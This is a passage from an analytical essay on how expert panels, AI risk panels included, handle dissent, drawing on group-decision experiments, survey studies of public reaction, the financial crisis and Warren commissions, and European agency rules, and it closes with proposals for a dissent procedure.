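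Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In the 1985 study that introduced the hidden profile, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 12% of divided groups chose the best answer, compared with 24% of the others, although they had expected disagreement to help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this test was weak because at most 15 of the 57 groups held the intended mix of opinions. In a 2002 study by Felix Brodbeck and others, half the groups succeeded when all three members disagreed, but 5% did when one member disagreed with the other two. In the 2006 experiment, it made no difference whether one member disagreed or all three did.

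Later work supports the idea that the amount of discussion matters. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) concluded in *Process gains in group decision making* that groups fail at these puzzles mainly because they share too little information, not because they favour facts everyone already knows. Even groups without these failings did not always find the answer.

In all these experiments, people encountered the dissent before they had finished deciding. A dissent annex usually comes when the majority text is nearly final, which is too late to lengthen the discussion. The experiments therefore support arguing early much more than printing an annex. A member who warns colleagues months ahead that she may dissent, as Deborah Stone did in 1989, is closer to the situation the psychologists studied.

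### How do readers react to a small minority?

Readers see the disagreements a panel publishes but not the ones its members settled. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate.

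Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes near-total agreement among scientists unless someone mentions a dispute. If readers make the same assumption about AI panels, they will see consensus in a report that leaves out its members' disagreements, though there may have been none. If support falls after people learn of a dissent, that could be a sensible correction, an overreaction or some of each. Philosophers disagree about whether the risk of an overreaction could ever justify keeping a dissent quiet.

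In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether giving readers exact numbers, such as 93 experts who agree and two who don't, would keep them from thinking the field is split.

He used real opinions from a panel of leading American economists on four questions, two with a strong consensus and two without. On one consensus question, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than policies such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. On one without consensus, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. The final sample was 393 Americans, each of whom saw the percentages for one question. Some also read a short comment from an economist on each side, labeled with the side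 it came from.

The pair of comments made the economists seem less united on the questions where they mostly agreed, but had little effect where they were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the high-consensus questions to guide government policy, even though the percentages were on the same screen.

The effects were modest, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation in people's ratings. When Koehler asked people how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the distortion was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People may have remembered the numbers reasonably well but still felt that the experts disagreed.

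Koehler had found something similar in three experiments on film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked a film and estimated its overall score. Those who also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst were less able to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, and so pay attention to it. A dissent annex might therefore distort readers' views a lot if a newspaper built a story around it, though presumably not if nobody opened it.

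The order of the comments affected one result. On a five-point scale, people rated the agreement among economists as a better guide to policy when the supporting comment came first (3.25) than when the opposing one did (2.87). Annexes normally come after the majority text, so this effect would help the majority if it also applies to long reports. It may not, because the comments were only two sentences and a report can run to 200 pages.

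Studies of climate change had similar results. In three experiments, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants gave the contrarians less weight when reminded how strongly experts agree, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. Some earlier studies that Koehler reviews had less consistent results. In one from 2012, conflicting news articles made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another less uncertain.

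It is also unclear how much perceived agreement affects what people want governments to do. A 2015 study reported that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change increased their support for action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of its data, found no significant difference in support between people who had seen the message and people who hadn't. So an annex might make a panel look divided without changing many opinions about policy.

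### When does an annex mislead more than silence?

These results suggest that readers may assume everyone agreed if they hear of no dissent, but may imagine a more even split than there was after reading an annex. Which mistake is worse depends on how many members dissented.

Take a panel of 12, and suppose that readers who hear of no dissent assume that all 12 agree, while readers of an annex assume an even split of six and six. (Both assumptions are deliberately extreme, and a signed annex would normally give readers a better idea of the numbers.)

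| Actual dissenters | Error without an annex | Error with an annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 member | 5 members |
| 3 | 3 members | 3 members |
| 5 | 5 members | 1 member |

In this example, an annex misleads readers about how the panel split unless more than a quarter of the members dissent, in which case it informs them. Real readers are unlikely to be this crude, since Koehler's participants were far from seeing an even split on the carbon tax. The threshold is therefore probably well below a quarter when the report gives a vote count.

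A lone dissenter may have spotted an error. Readers who learn of the error may be better off, even if they overestimate how much support she has.

### Do officials and journalists read annexes?

The experiments on readers made sure that participants saw the disagreement, but readers of an actual report may miss a dissent on page 86. We found no direct measurement of how often officials or journalists read annexes, and no study from 2025 or 2026 of how the public or officials react when AI experts disagree.

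The cases in earlier sections only hint at an answer. Computer Weekly left out Ciarán Seoighe's objections, but British ministers cited the Warnock committee's divisions in Parliament.

Officials may also react differently from the public. An adviser who has worked with many panels is less likely to assume that all the members agreed, so learning of a dissent might sway her less than it swayed Aklin and Urpelainen's respondents. If she opposes the policy, she may also have a stronger reason to exaggerate a split. A researcher could test officials' reactions fairly cheaply by giving them the same report with and without an annex and asking what they thought the panel believed.

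### From groups of three to a panel of forty

The group experiments suggest one way open argument could help AI panels, where specialists hold different information. A computer security researcher may know about attacks that a labour economist has never heard of. If both accept a paragraph for different reasons, they may approve it without comparing what they know, like the students who named the same pilot and stopped talking. An objection could prompt the comparison even if the objector turns out to be wrong.

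The size of the benefit is much harder to estimate. In the experiments by Moscovici and by Schulz-Hardt, the minority was typically a third of the group, equivalent to about 13 members of a 40-person panel. A lone dissenter on such a panel is in a much weaker position and would also struggle to be heard, because a two-hour meeting gives each member three minutes. The groups of four to six people who draft individual chapters are more like the laboratory groups, so an objection may do more good there than in a full meeting.

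A panel's long timetable could strengthen or weaken the effect of dissent. Panel members can circulate papers, whereas the students had to work from memory, so panels have less need of disagreement to bring out the facts. Dissent may also take time to have an influence. Tafani and colleagues, working in a French-language research tradition that followed Moscovici, found in 2003 that a minority's private influence on people's ideas about drugs was still present ten days later. *Individual and group differences in minority influence*, a thesis on student opinion about tuition fees, also found that minorities had more delayed influence than majorities, although its results were mixed overall. But months of meetings give the majority time to wear a dissenter down. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that on real juries,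 the majority on the first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time.

The students also knew that a right answer existed, and they could have found it by combining all their facts. Forty specialists could share everything they know about AI and still be unable to work out the chance of a catastrophe. A longer discussion might help them describe the uncertainty better without leading them to agree.

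Finally, the experimenters chose the question and the list of candidates, so participants could not object that the airline should be hiring for a different job. Most of the recorded dissents on AI panels have been objections of that kind, which dispute the question itself.

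## Do formal dissent channels protect disagreement or contain it?

A formal dissent channel can protect disagreement and contain it at the same time. In 2011 the commission that investigated the US financial crisis let its dissenters write as much as they liked in the official edition of its report, but gave each of them only nine pages in the edition sold in bookshops. Much of the containment happens earlier, when a panel chooses its scope and negotiates wording. The number of dissents a panel publishes is a poor guide to how much it protects or contains disagreement.

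### The case for open disagreement

Philosophers of science have often treated consensus as a sign of progress or even of truth. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argued that science has often progressed without consensus, and that philosophers should work out what makes dissent reasonable. If she is right, a panel that can't agree hasn't failed and needn't hide its disagreement. However, her argument suits research better than advice, because a field can pursue rival theories for decades, while a minister may have to decide about a safeguard within months.

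Haixin Dang argues in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* that a group can be justified in asserting a conclusion even if its members disagree about the reasons for it, provided that their disagreement is itself justified. Suppose that every member of a panel wants governments to test AI agents before release. One member fears that criminals will use the agents, and another fears that the agents will escape human control. Both can sign the recommendation in good conscience, but they would design different tests. A government that reads only the shared conclusion might build the wrong tests. Dang wants minority reports alongside majority ones because a majority report can hide conflicting lines of evidence behind a single claim.

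Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, called in 2010 for advice that is "plural and conditional". In the earlier example of twelve members who split between 1% and 20%, such advice might give 1% if tests of today's systems are a good guide to the next ten years and 20% if they aren't. All twelve could probably sign that, so they wouldn't need an annex.

There is also a political argument. Moore and MacKenzie argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement among advisers makes it harder for leaders to blur expert advice with political judgment. A minister whose advisers have publicly disagreed can't easily claim to be just following the science, and has to explain why she chose one side. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has proposed that expert bodies adopt the US Supreme Court's practice of written dissents. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in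 the climate crisis* summarises her reasoning that the public expects advice to be neutral and useful, but useful advice has to include some value judgments. Published dissents help outsiders notice those judgments.

A few dissents can make the majority more believable. If 38 of 40 members support a finding and two publish objections, readers learn that members were free to object. Unanimous support could reflect either agreement or pressure. In 1988, 33 doctors, ethicists and economists from ten countries wrote guidelines on when to stop medical treatment. They called the result a consensus despite minority dissents on two details, according to Benjamin in *The Value of Consensus*. The dissents seem unlikely to have harmed the guidelines.

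### The case for limits

Some dissent makes science worse. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued this in 2015, with climate science as their main example. Researchers who have to keep answering bad objections lose time, and if the objectors are hostile enough, they may start to avoid the subject. Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent is harmful when four conditions hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences
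- the dissenting research breaks established standards
- it protects producers from costly mistakes at the public's expense
- the costs to producers and to the public fall largely on different people

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that criteria for identifying harmful dissent don't do so reliably and may discourage legitimate dissent.

For AI panels, their reply seems right. The second condition depends on established standards, and the field has few for estimating the chance that people lose control of an AI system, so each side could accuse the other of violating them. The conditions are also lopsided. An AI company's employee who thinks a panel overstates a danger might meet all four, but an academic who thinks the panel understates it could hardly meet the third, however poor her evidence. A panel dissent also does less of the damage that Biddle and Leuschner describe,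 because the appointing body chose the dissenter and the majority can answer her once, in print.

A better reason to limit dissents is that interested parties can exploit them regardless of their quality, as happened within weeks of the financial crisis report.

### Nine pages each

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain what caused the crisis. Democrats appointed six members, including the chairman, Phil Angelides, and Republicans appointed four, including the vice chairman, Bill Thomas. In January 2011 the six Democrats adopted a report of more than 500 pages, which called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate management. Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin wrote a joint dissent whose explanation of the crisis began with a global credit bubble. Peter Wallison dissented alone and blamed US government housing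 policy.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Amendment to Commission Rules* (2010) allowed any commissioner to submit dissenting views for publication in the report sent to the president and Congress. The chairman set the deadline, and the commission would leave out anything submitted late.

The argument over length began two weeks after members approved the rule. According to staff notes of a meeting that November (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2010), Angelides said there would be no length limit online or in the government's printed edition, but the commercial publisher could manage only about 480 pages. Thomas objected that this would leave 20 pages for the minority and 460 for the majority. Wallison called the proposal a breach of trust. Hennessey suggested that dissenters commit to a maximum word count and then see whether everything would fit in every edition.

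By January the dissenters were allowed nine pages each. Thomas pointed out that the book had since grown by 50 pages and asked whether they could have ten. Angelides replied, "I think the pages are set," according to the meeting notes (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011).

At nine pages each, the four dissenters had 36 pages, or about 7% of a 500-page book, though they made up 40% of the members. The comparison is a little unfair to the majority, because much of the book is a history of the crisis, and the dissenters didn't reject all of it. The limit affected the dissenters very differently. Three members writing together had 27 pages between them, exactly the length of their dissent by Hennessey's count. Wallison's dissent took up nearly 100 pages of the official edition, but he was allowed only nine in the bookshop edition.

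Thomas was at least as annoyed about where the dissents were placed. In *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2011), the transcript of a hearing that February, he said that a congressional report normally includes the minority's position, but that this commission had voted 6–4 to change dissents "in" the report to dissents "with" it. He held up the commercial edition and complained that 400 pages separated the majority's findings from the dissents. Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought the placement was irrelevant because "the information is out there".

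Frank was mostly right about these four dissenters. KUNC's public radio story *The Crisis Reports* (2011) compared the majority's 6,711 footnotes with the joint dissent's nine. Congress invited three of the four to testify. Wallison noted in RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011) that anyone could read his dissent through the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Economists who studied whether housing policy had caused the crisis later cited it. But the dissenters included a former committee chairman and a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, and their party had just won the House. Ciarán Seoighe, who had 150 words on page 86 of the 2024 interim report on AI, had no such advantages, so placement probably mattered more for him.

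The timetable was tight too. The commission approved its report on the morning of 23 December 2010, and dissents were due by 5 p.m. on Christmas Eve. Dissenters could revise them until 5 p.m. on 6 January, in response to late changes in the report. When Thomas complained that staff could keep changing the majority's text overnight, after the dissenters' deadline, the executive director answered that they were only correcting facts and shortening endnotes. But all ten members had voted for this schedule, on Wallison's motion, so the majority didn't simply impose it.

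### What politicians did with the dissents

At the hearing, the Republican Ed Royce praised Wallison's dissent for properly describing the government's role in the crisis. Frank, whose name is on the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that tightened financial regulation, used the same dissent to argue for keeping that law. He read aloud a passage in which Wallison complained that part of his three Republican colleagues' dissent supported the law's rationale. Another Republican, Patrick McHenry, said that three opinions from ten commissioners cast doubt on the majority's objectivity. Insurance Journal (2011) had already written on the day of publication that the documents gave both sides material for their arguments and that the party-line vote had weakened the report.

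The three documents also made the commission look more divided than it was on some questions. Frank described the overall split as 6–3–1 but counted several issues on which it was 9–1. For example, only Wallison thought the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, had been a major cause of the crisis. PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* found that the majority and the three joint dissenters both blamed mortgage lenders and the way banks had turned mortgages into securities.

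So the worry about exploitation is justified, but it is a weak reason to hide dissents. In December, before the commission voted, the four Republicans had already published a primer with their own account of the crisis, so politicians would have had something to quote even if the report had contained no dissents.

### Containment before anyone writes a dissent

Thomas thought the appointments had settled the outcome, since any six votes could approve the report and Democrats had chosen six members. *Top Republican decries 'partisan environment' of financial crisis inquiry* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes him as saying "the math is simple". Six members who can win every vote have little reason to bargain with the other four. Thomas preferred commissions that need a supermajority, such as an earlier one on Medicare and President Obama's commission on the national debt. A supermajority rule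 protects a minority mainly by letting it block the report. Both commissions fell short of the votes they needed, so neither formally adopted a plan.

Controlling the wording of a report can also contain disagreement. According to The American Prospect, the six Democrats voted down a proposal to keep terms such as "deregulation" and "interconnection" out of the financial crisis report. In that case, the minority tried to control the framing. If it had succeeded, the majority would have had to describe what it saw as a main cause of the crisis without the usual word for it.

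Definitions are harder to object to because they look technical. Salvaggio argues that the UN panel's definition of AI hides the people who build it, and that governments will overlook those people in their policies too. He compares four official definitions, the first two from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Definition | What it includes about objectives | Describes AI as "designed" to operate with some autonomy? |
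|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Nothing | No |

The UN panel defines AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio calls this a "system from nowhere". He argues that if AI is described this way, people will ask what the systems do and forget to ask which company chose the training data or what it rewarded the model for. He thinks the panel arrived at this definition because it sought a neutral consensus, and naming the companies responsible would have looked political.

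The comparison is useful, but the conclusion is too strong, because a definition can influence whom readers hold responsible without settling the question. The EU's definition, like the UN panel's, leaves out who sets the objectives, yet the AI Act places legal duties on the companies that provide AI systems. The UN panel itself wrote that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a sentence that Salvaggio approves of.

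Even so, his objection would be hard to express through most dissent channels. The definition contains no false statement to correct, and Salvaggio needed four documents and a table to explain what was missing. A panel member who agreed with him could attach a footnote to page 11, but the effect that worries him is spread over the whole report. A narrower scope causes a similar problem. Because the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covered only emerging risks, a member who cared most about bias had no chapter to object to.

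Organisers can also go wrong by planning for disagreement. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, warn about "misidentified dissent", which can arise when a discussion starts as a contest between opposing positions. CERRIE, a British radiation committee, may be an example, because the minister picked its members to represent rival views. Someone who joins a panel as the spokesman for one side may find it hard to agree with some of what the other side believes.

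After a member has written a dissent, the majority can still leave it out of the summary or have the last word. In the 1991 appendix, Deborah Stone's colleagues replied to her dissent, and she had no chance to answer. The reply helped readers, and an exchange has to end somewhere, but the side that controls the printing usually decides where.

### A bargaining model

Judging a panel by counting its annexes is a mistake, as a simple model shows. The model and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a member objects to a passage late in drafting. Two comparisons determine what happens next.

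1. Like the judges in the earlier model, the member weighs the benefit of publishing a dissent against the personal cost. If the cost is higher, she drops the objection.
2. If the benefit is higher, the majority has to take her threat seriously. It weighs the cost of rewording the passage against the harm that a published dissent would do. If rewording costs less, it rewords. Otherwise it lets her publish.

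Take 20 objections. Members drop eight, the majority rewords eight passages, and the panel prints four dissents. Readers see only the last four. They would see the same number from three very different panels:

| | Objections | Dropped | Reworded | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel above | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| A panel that wears objectors down | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| A panel that accommodates them | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
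| A panel with few disagreements | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A panel that prints four dissent annexes may have suppressed other objections, reworded its report to accommodate them, or nearly agreed from the start. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If a panel prints fewer dissents than its predecessor, members may have become more afraid to object, or the majority may have become more willing to reword the report.

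The model also predicts that the majority will let a member publish her dissent when it would do little harm, perhaps because the argument is weak, or when rewording the report to satisfy her would require major concessions, perhaps because she wants a different report. Annexes should therefore contain a mix of the least important objections and the most fundamental ones. That would fit the recorded dissents on AI panels, which are mostly about scope and values.

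Now suppose that nobody reads annexes and every member knows it. A published dissent no longer embarrasses the majority, and its author can't influence readers. Members now drop six of the 12 objections they were prepared to publish: four that would have won new wording and two that the panel would have printed. The majority changes its wording to meet one of the other six, because it gives up nothing by doing so, and prints the remaining five. The totals are now 14 objections dropped, one met with new wording and five printed.

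The panel publishes five dissents instead of the previous four, although objectors have lost nearly all their influence on the text. With other numbers the count could fall, but the example shows that an increase in dissents can be a sign of a weaker channel. It also shows how people who never read a dissent can benefit from the few who do. The majority rewords the text because it expects somebody, perhaps a journalist or an opposition politician, to read the dissent.

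The model leaves out persuasion. Colleagues sometimes accept an objection because it is correct, whether or not the objector would have published it. The model also counts every rewording as a success for the objector, which is too generous.

### Senator Russell's "little old thread"

The Warren Commission, which investigated President Kennedy's assassination, reworded a passage to avoid a dissent and left readers worse informed. Its staff had concluded that a single bullet passed through Kennedy and then wounded John Connally, the governor of Texas, who was riding in the same car. The number of bullets mattered because the two men seemed to have been hit so close together in time that one gunman might not have had time to fire twice. Connally testified that a separate bullet hit him, and Richard Russell, a Georgia senator and one of the seven commissioners, believed him and refused to sign.

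Russell said in AP's *Russell Criticizes JFK Report But He Supports Conclusions* that he wanted a note on the page recording his dissent, but that Earl Warren, the chairman, refused and rewrote the passage himself. The published version describes "very persuasive evidence" for the single bullet, but adds that Connally's testimony and other factors led to "some difference of opinion as to this probability". It then says that no member doubted where the shots came from.

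President Johnson phoned Russell on the evening of the commission's last meeting, 18 September 1964. According to the transcript in *Richard Russell and the Warren Report*, Russell told him that he had finally "made them say there was a difference in the commission". But the commission did not specify in the published sentence whose opinions differed, so a reader could easily mistake disagreement on the panel for disagreement among outside experts. Russell seems not to have noticed the ambiguity.

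When Johnson asked whether the report was unanimous, Russell said it was. He explained that he had tried to get a dissent in, but the others would "trade me out of it by giving me a little old thread of it".

The trade fits the model well. Warren wanted a unanimous report to calm the public, and a published dissent from a powerful senator would have seriously undermined that aim, while adding one vague clause did it little harm. Russell won a concession for his objection, and he supported the report's main conclusions anyway.

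The compromise wording was bad for readers, whoever was right about the bullet. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dodging The Magic Bullet* summarises the historian Max Holland's argument that the evidence for the single bullet was unambiguous and that the compromise introduced unwarranted doubt. If he is right, the new wording made the finding look weaker than it was. It also hid a commissioner's outright rejection of the finding, which readers needed to know about if Russell was right. A signed note from Russell would have served them better in both cases. They could have seen that his objection relied heavily on Connally's memory and that, as he told Johnson, he hadn't heard all the evidence.

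The official minutes of the meeting describe the dispute only as a discussion of two chapters and an instruction to make sure the conclusions didn't conflict. They also record a decision to order leather-bound copies with the recipients' names stamped in gold. Johnson learned about the dissent by telephone within hours, before the public did, and told Russell that he didn't believe the single-bullet theory either.

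The change from "red lines" to "critical concerns" in the EU's ethics guidelines may have been a similar trade, though the dissenter in that case went to a newspaper.

### How to tell protection from containment

An outsider can't tell from the number of annexes whether a dissent channel protects disagreement or contains it. The table lists some observations that would be evidence for one or the other.

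| Where to look | Suggests protection | Suggests containment |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised during drafting | A record of each one and what became of it | No trace except the printed dissents |
| Passages reworded after an objection | More exact about who disagrees and why | Vaguer than the earlier draft |
| Summary | Mentions the split | Reads as if everyone agreed |
| The majority's description of the dissent | The dissenter accepts it as fair | The dissenter disputes it and can't reply |
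| Objections to scope | The panel changes the scope or explains why it won't | The next report has the same scope and no explanation |
| Later readers | Discuss the argument | Ignore it, or mention only that there was a split |

A dissent channel protects disagreement when other people can find the dissenters' argument and judge it, whether or not the dissenters get their way. CERRIE's dissenters were probably wrong about the size of the risk, and a channel that protected them properly would still have left the majority's conclusion unchanged.

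The second row is probably the most revealing because it covers objections that readers never see, but checking it requires the drafts. Someone who compared successive drafts of the Warren report would find the text becoming less clear as the dispute was settled. The 2002 fuel economy committee, by contrast, made its finding more exact with the words "all but two members".

The financial crisis commission is a mixed case. Its dissenters found readers, and its once-confidential meeting notes are now public, which is how we know about the argument over nine pages or ten. But the dissents were still 400 pages away from the conclusions in the edition most book buyers would have seen.

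For most AI panels, outsiders can't check the first two rows because the drafts and objections stay private, but they can at least partly check the other four. The US committee's later papers took up much of what its four dissenters had asked for, which is a fairly good sign. The UN panel has published no drafts, record of objections or dissents. Its July report would look the same whether members settled every dispute by making the text more exact or gave up.

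## What should a dissent procedure for an AI risk panel contain?

An AI panel could write a decent dissent procedure in two pages, mostly by copying existing ones. European food and medicines panels already publish signed dissents with reasons, and the IPCC has a useful rule for separating scientific objections from political ones. None of these procedures deals well with a member who thinks the report is about the wrong subject. That has been the usual complaint on AI panels, so a panel would have to write this part itself.

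### Rules for climate, food and medicines

The IPCC's rule is the loosest. Under its principles, if members can't reach consensus on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded" (IPCC, 2013). In practice this right belongs to governments, because their delegates make up the sessions that approve and accept reports. The scientists who write the chapters have only a duty, set out in the IPCC's more detailed procedures (IPCC, 2013), to report competing views in the field. An author who disagrees with her co-authors can appeal to that duty, but it doesn't entitle her to a signed note.

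In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence in an IPCC summary for policymakers. A few objectors go into a "huddle" at the back of the room, while a larger number get a formal side meeting, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote, but delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to delete the passage. They nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign.

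For food, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) states that "minority opinions shall be recorded." EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2017) sets out the procedure. EFSA assesses food risks for the EU through panels of 15 to 25 scientists, who decide by majority. Members at the meeting must vote for or against a draft, and in a written vote silence doesn't count as approval, though the EU's AI panel may use a procedure in which silence does count. A minority opinion must name its author, give arguments and "clearly identify the part of the opinion" it disputes. The author must explain it no later than the meeting at which the panel votes on the draft. The panel must then discuss it, and the panel's comments go in the published minutes.

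The European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) requires the committee to seek consensus. If it can't reach one, an opinion needs the votes of more than half the members. Dissenters must clearly explain their reasons in writing, and the agency publishes their names and reasons with the opinion. Members from countries in the European Economic Area but outside the EU, such as Norway, can't vote, but the committee still appends their dissents. An AI panel could also append dissents from advisers who don't have a vote.

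The medicines committee also has a good rule for failed votes. If fewer than half its members support approving a drug, its opinion counts as negative, so the members who wanted approval have a text to dissent from. The EU's AI panel could apply the same rule to proposed alerts that fall short of a majority.

The only figure on how often dissent procedures are used is for medicines. OncoDaily's *From Ambition to Execution* reports that the medicines committee reached 92% of its 2024 opinions by consensus, so about one in 12 were adopted without it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for EFSA or the IPCC.

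### Who should be able to dissent, and about what?

The *International AI Safety Report*'s procedures allowed only government nominees to add a note of dissent. One argument for including writers and senior advisers is that they know the evidence best and readers trust the report partly because of their names. The main objection is practical. With over 100 contributors, the dissents could be longer than the report itself, and many could come from people who worked on only one chapter.

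Under EFSA's *Working practices*, a working group of panel members and outside specialists drafts each opinion. If its members still disagree at the end, their views go in the minutes, but only members of the full panel can attach a minority opinion. An AI panel could sensibly adopt a similar compromise, letting panel members, lead writers and senior advisers attach minority opinions and giving everyone else the right to a line in the published minutes.

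The procedure should let panel members dissent from any chapter, including those outside their own field. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 disagreements over new drugs between 2011 and 2015. Only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The other 137 were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. The reviewers were agency staff, not an advisory panel, but an AI panel similarly mixes disciplines, and a security researcher's most useful objection may well be to something an economist wrote.

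EFSA's requirement to identify the disputed passage makes dissents easier to check, but a member who objects to an omission has no passage to identify. The National Academies' older rule has a similar gap, since it confines dissents to the study's charge. An AI panel should therefore accept a second kind of dissent, in which the member states the question the report should have answered and points to evidence that would help answer it. Requiring evidence would discourage members from just listing their favourite subjects.

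### Notice, names and length

A dissenter should give notice while the panel can still change its mind, which is when disagreement helped in the hidden-profile experiments. EFSA's deadline guarantees a discussion but comes late for a major rewrite. However, a member often can't tell whether she objects until she sees the final wording, and early notice may harden positions on both sides.

The procedure should set two deadlines. Members would give brief notice of a planned dissent when the first full draft circulates, and submit the finished dissent about ten days after the panel freezes the majority text. The freeze would prevent the late edits that dissenters on the US financial crisis commission complained about. A member who gave no notice should still be able to dissent if the passage they object to changed late.

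Names help readers judge a dissenter's expertise and interests, but they also let an employer or a government identify her. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary for researchers who study meaning, allowed contributors to dissent anonymously from any definition, and every dissenter chose to be named. One of its reasons for identifying dissenters is that a name connects the objection to the person's other research. This is encouraging but weak evidence for AI panels, because an argument over a definition is unlikely to get anyone fired. A panel could print names by default and let someone other than the chair grant exceptions. For an anonymous dissent, it should at least print the member's field and type of employer.

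A short limit forces a dissenter to choose her best point and makes people more likely to read it, but an objection to the whole approach rarely fits on a page. The panel could print up to 1,000 words of each dissent in every edition of the report and put a longer version online. It should count words per dissent rather than pages per person, so that members who write together don't get extra room, as they did on the crisis commission.

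### Staff help, the summary and the reply

A panel's staff normally research, edit and check the majority text, while a dissenter may have no help. Judges with heavier caseloads dissent less, so giving dissenters help would probably lead members to write up some objections they now drop. But the staff work for the chair, so a dissenter may not trust them, and they may not like helping to criticize their own work. Hiring an outside fact-checker for two or three days would avoid both problems.

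The fact-checker should not be able to block publication. CERRIE's majority left out a dissent, citing alleged errors and legal liability. If a dissenter refuses to correct a claim, the panel can print the claim with a note explaining the error. The rules should also state that only the signers are responsible for a dissent, though a lawyer would have to check how much that protects the other panel members.

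The summary should mention any dissent, since many ministers will read nothing else. But Koehler's results suggest that quoting both sides there would make the panel look more divided than it is. The summary should therefore give only the number of dissenters, the point in dispute and a page number, and leave the argument for the annex. The glossary's contributors gave more detail than a head count would, publishing their average support for every definition and how confident they were.

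The majority should be able to reply to a dissent, and the dissenter should then be able to answer that reply, a chance Deborah Stone never had. It seems fair to limit the reply to the length of the dissent and the answer to 100 words. The majority has the rest of the report to make its case, though it might still object to the dissenter having the last word.

Only some of these choices have much evidence behind them.

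| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Who may dissent | Judgement. The US drug disagreements are a reason not to restrict people to their own field |
| Early notice | Experiments with small groups of students, the best evidence on this list |
| Names | Judgement, plus one glossary |
| Length | Judgement |
| Staff help | Indirect evidence from judges' workloads |
| Numbers but no quotations in the summary | Survey experiments with the public, not with officials |
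| One reply and one answer | Judgement |

### Governments and political reservations

A government nominee can use a dissent to protect a national position. After governments approved the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the meeting report that the approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings" (quoted in De Pryck). This general disclaimer gives scientists no information about which finding might be wrong.

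Readers may also treat a nominee's own opinion as official. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes from Ciarán Seoighe's page in the interim safety report, where he complained about the report's tone. It attributes the complaint to "the Irish representative", though he may have been speaking only for himself.

The European agencies limit government influence over panel members through their membership rules. EFSA's panel members may not represent the opinion of a member state. Governments appoint most of the medicines committee, but they must not give members instructions that conflict with their tasks. A ministry could still pressure a member privately, but a written ban gives the member grounds to ignore it.

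The IPCC records differences over science in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure in the report of the session. An AI panel should do the same and publish a separate record for each kind. A nominee who thinks a risk estimate ignores important evidence would write an ordinary dissent. A nominee whose government dislikes what the estimate implies for its chip exports would have the objection noted in the meeting record, under the country's name.

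A chair who sorts the objections could misuse that power to bury an awkward one. Seoighe's entries would have been hard to classify because they concerned tone and coverage, which are not quite science or policy. A strict chair might have moved both entries to the minutes, and the series would have lost its only page of named dissent. When the category is unclear, the objection should stay in the report, and its author should have to state whether she is writing for herself or for her government.

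The argument for letting governments write footnotes is that a delegate who can't register an objection may instead try to get the sentence deleted or made vague, which harms every reader. This problem should be smaller on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose July report states that members serve in their personal capacities and do not represent governments. Governments can also object elsewhere. For example, the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

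### The Oxford proposal

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative while governments were still negotiating the UN panel's design. It offers more on dissent than most proposals for AI panels, but it gives the right to dissent to states, not scientists.

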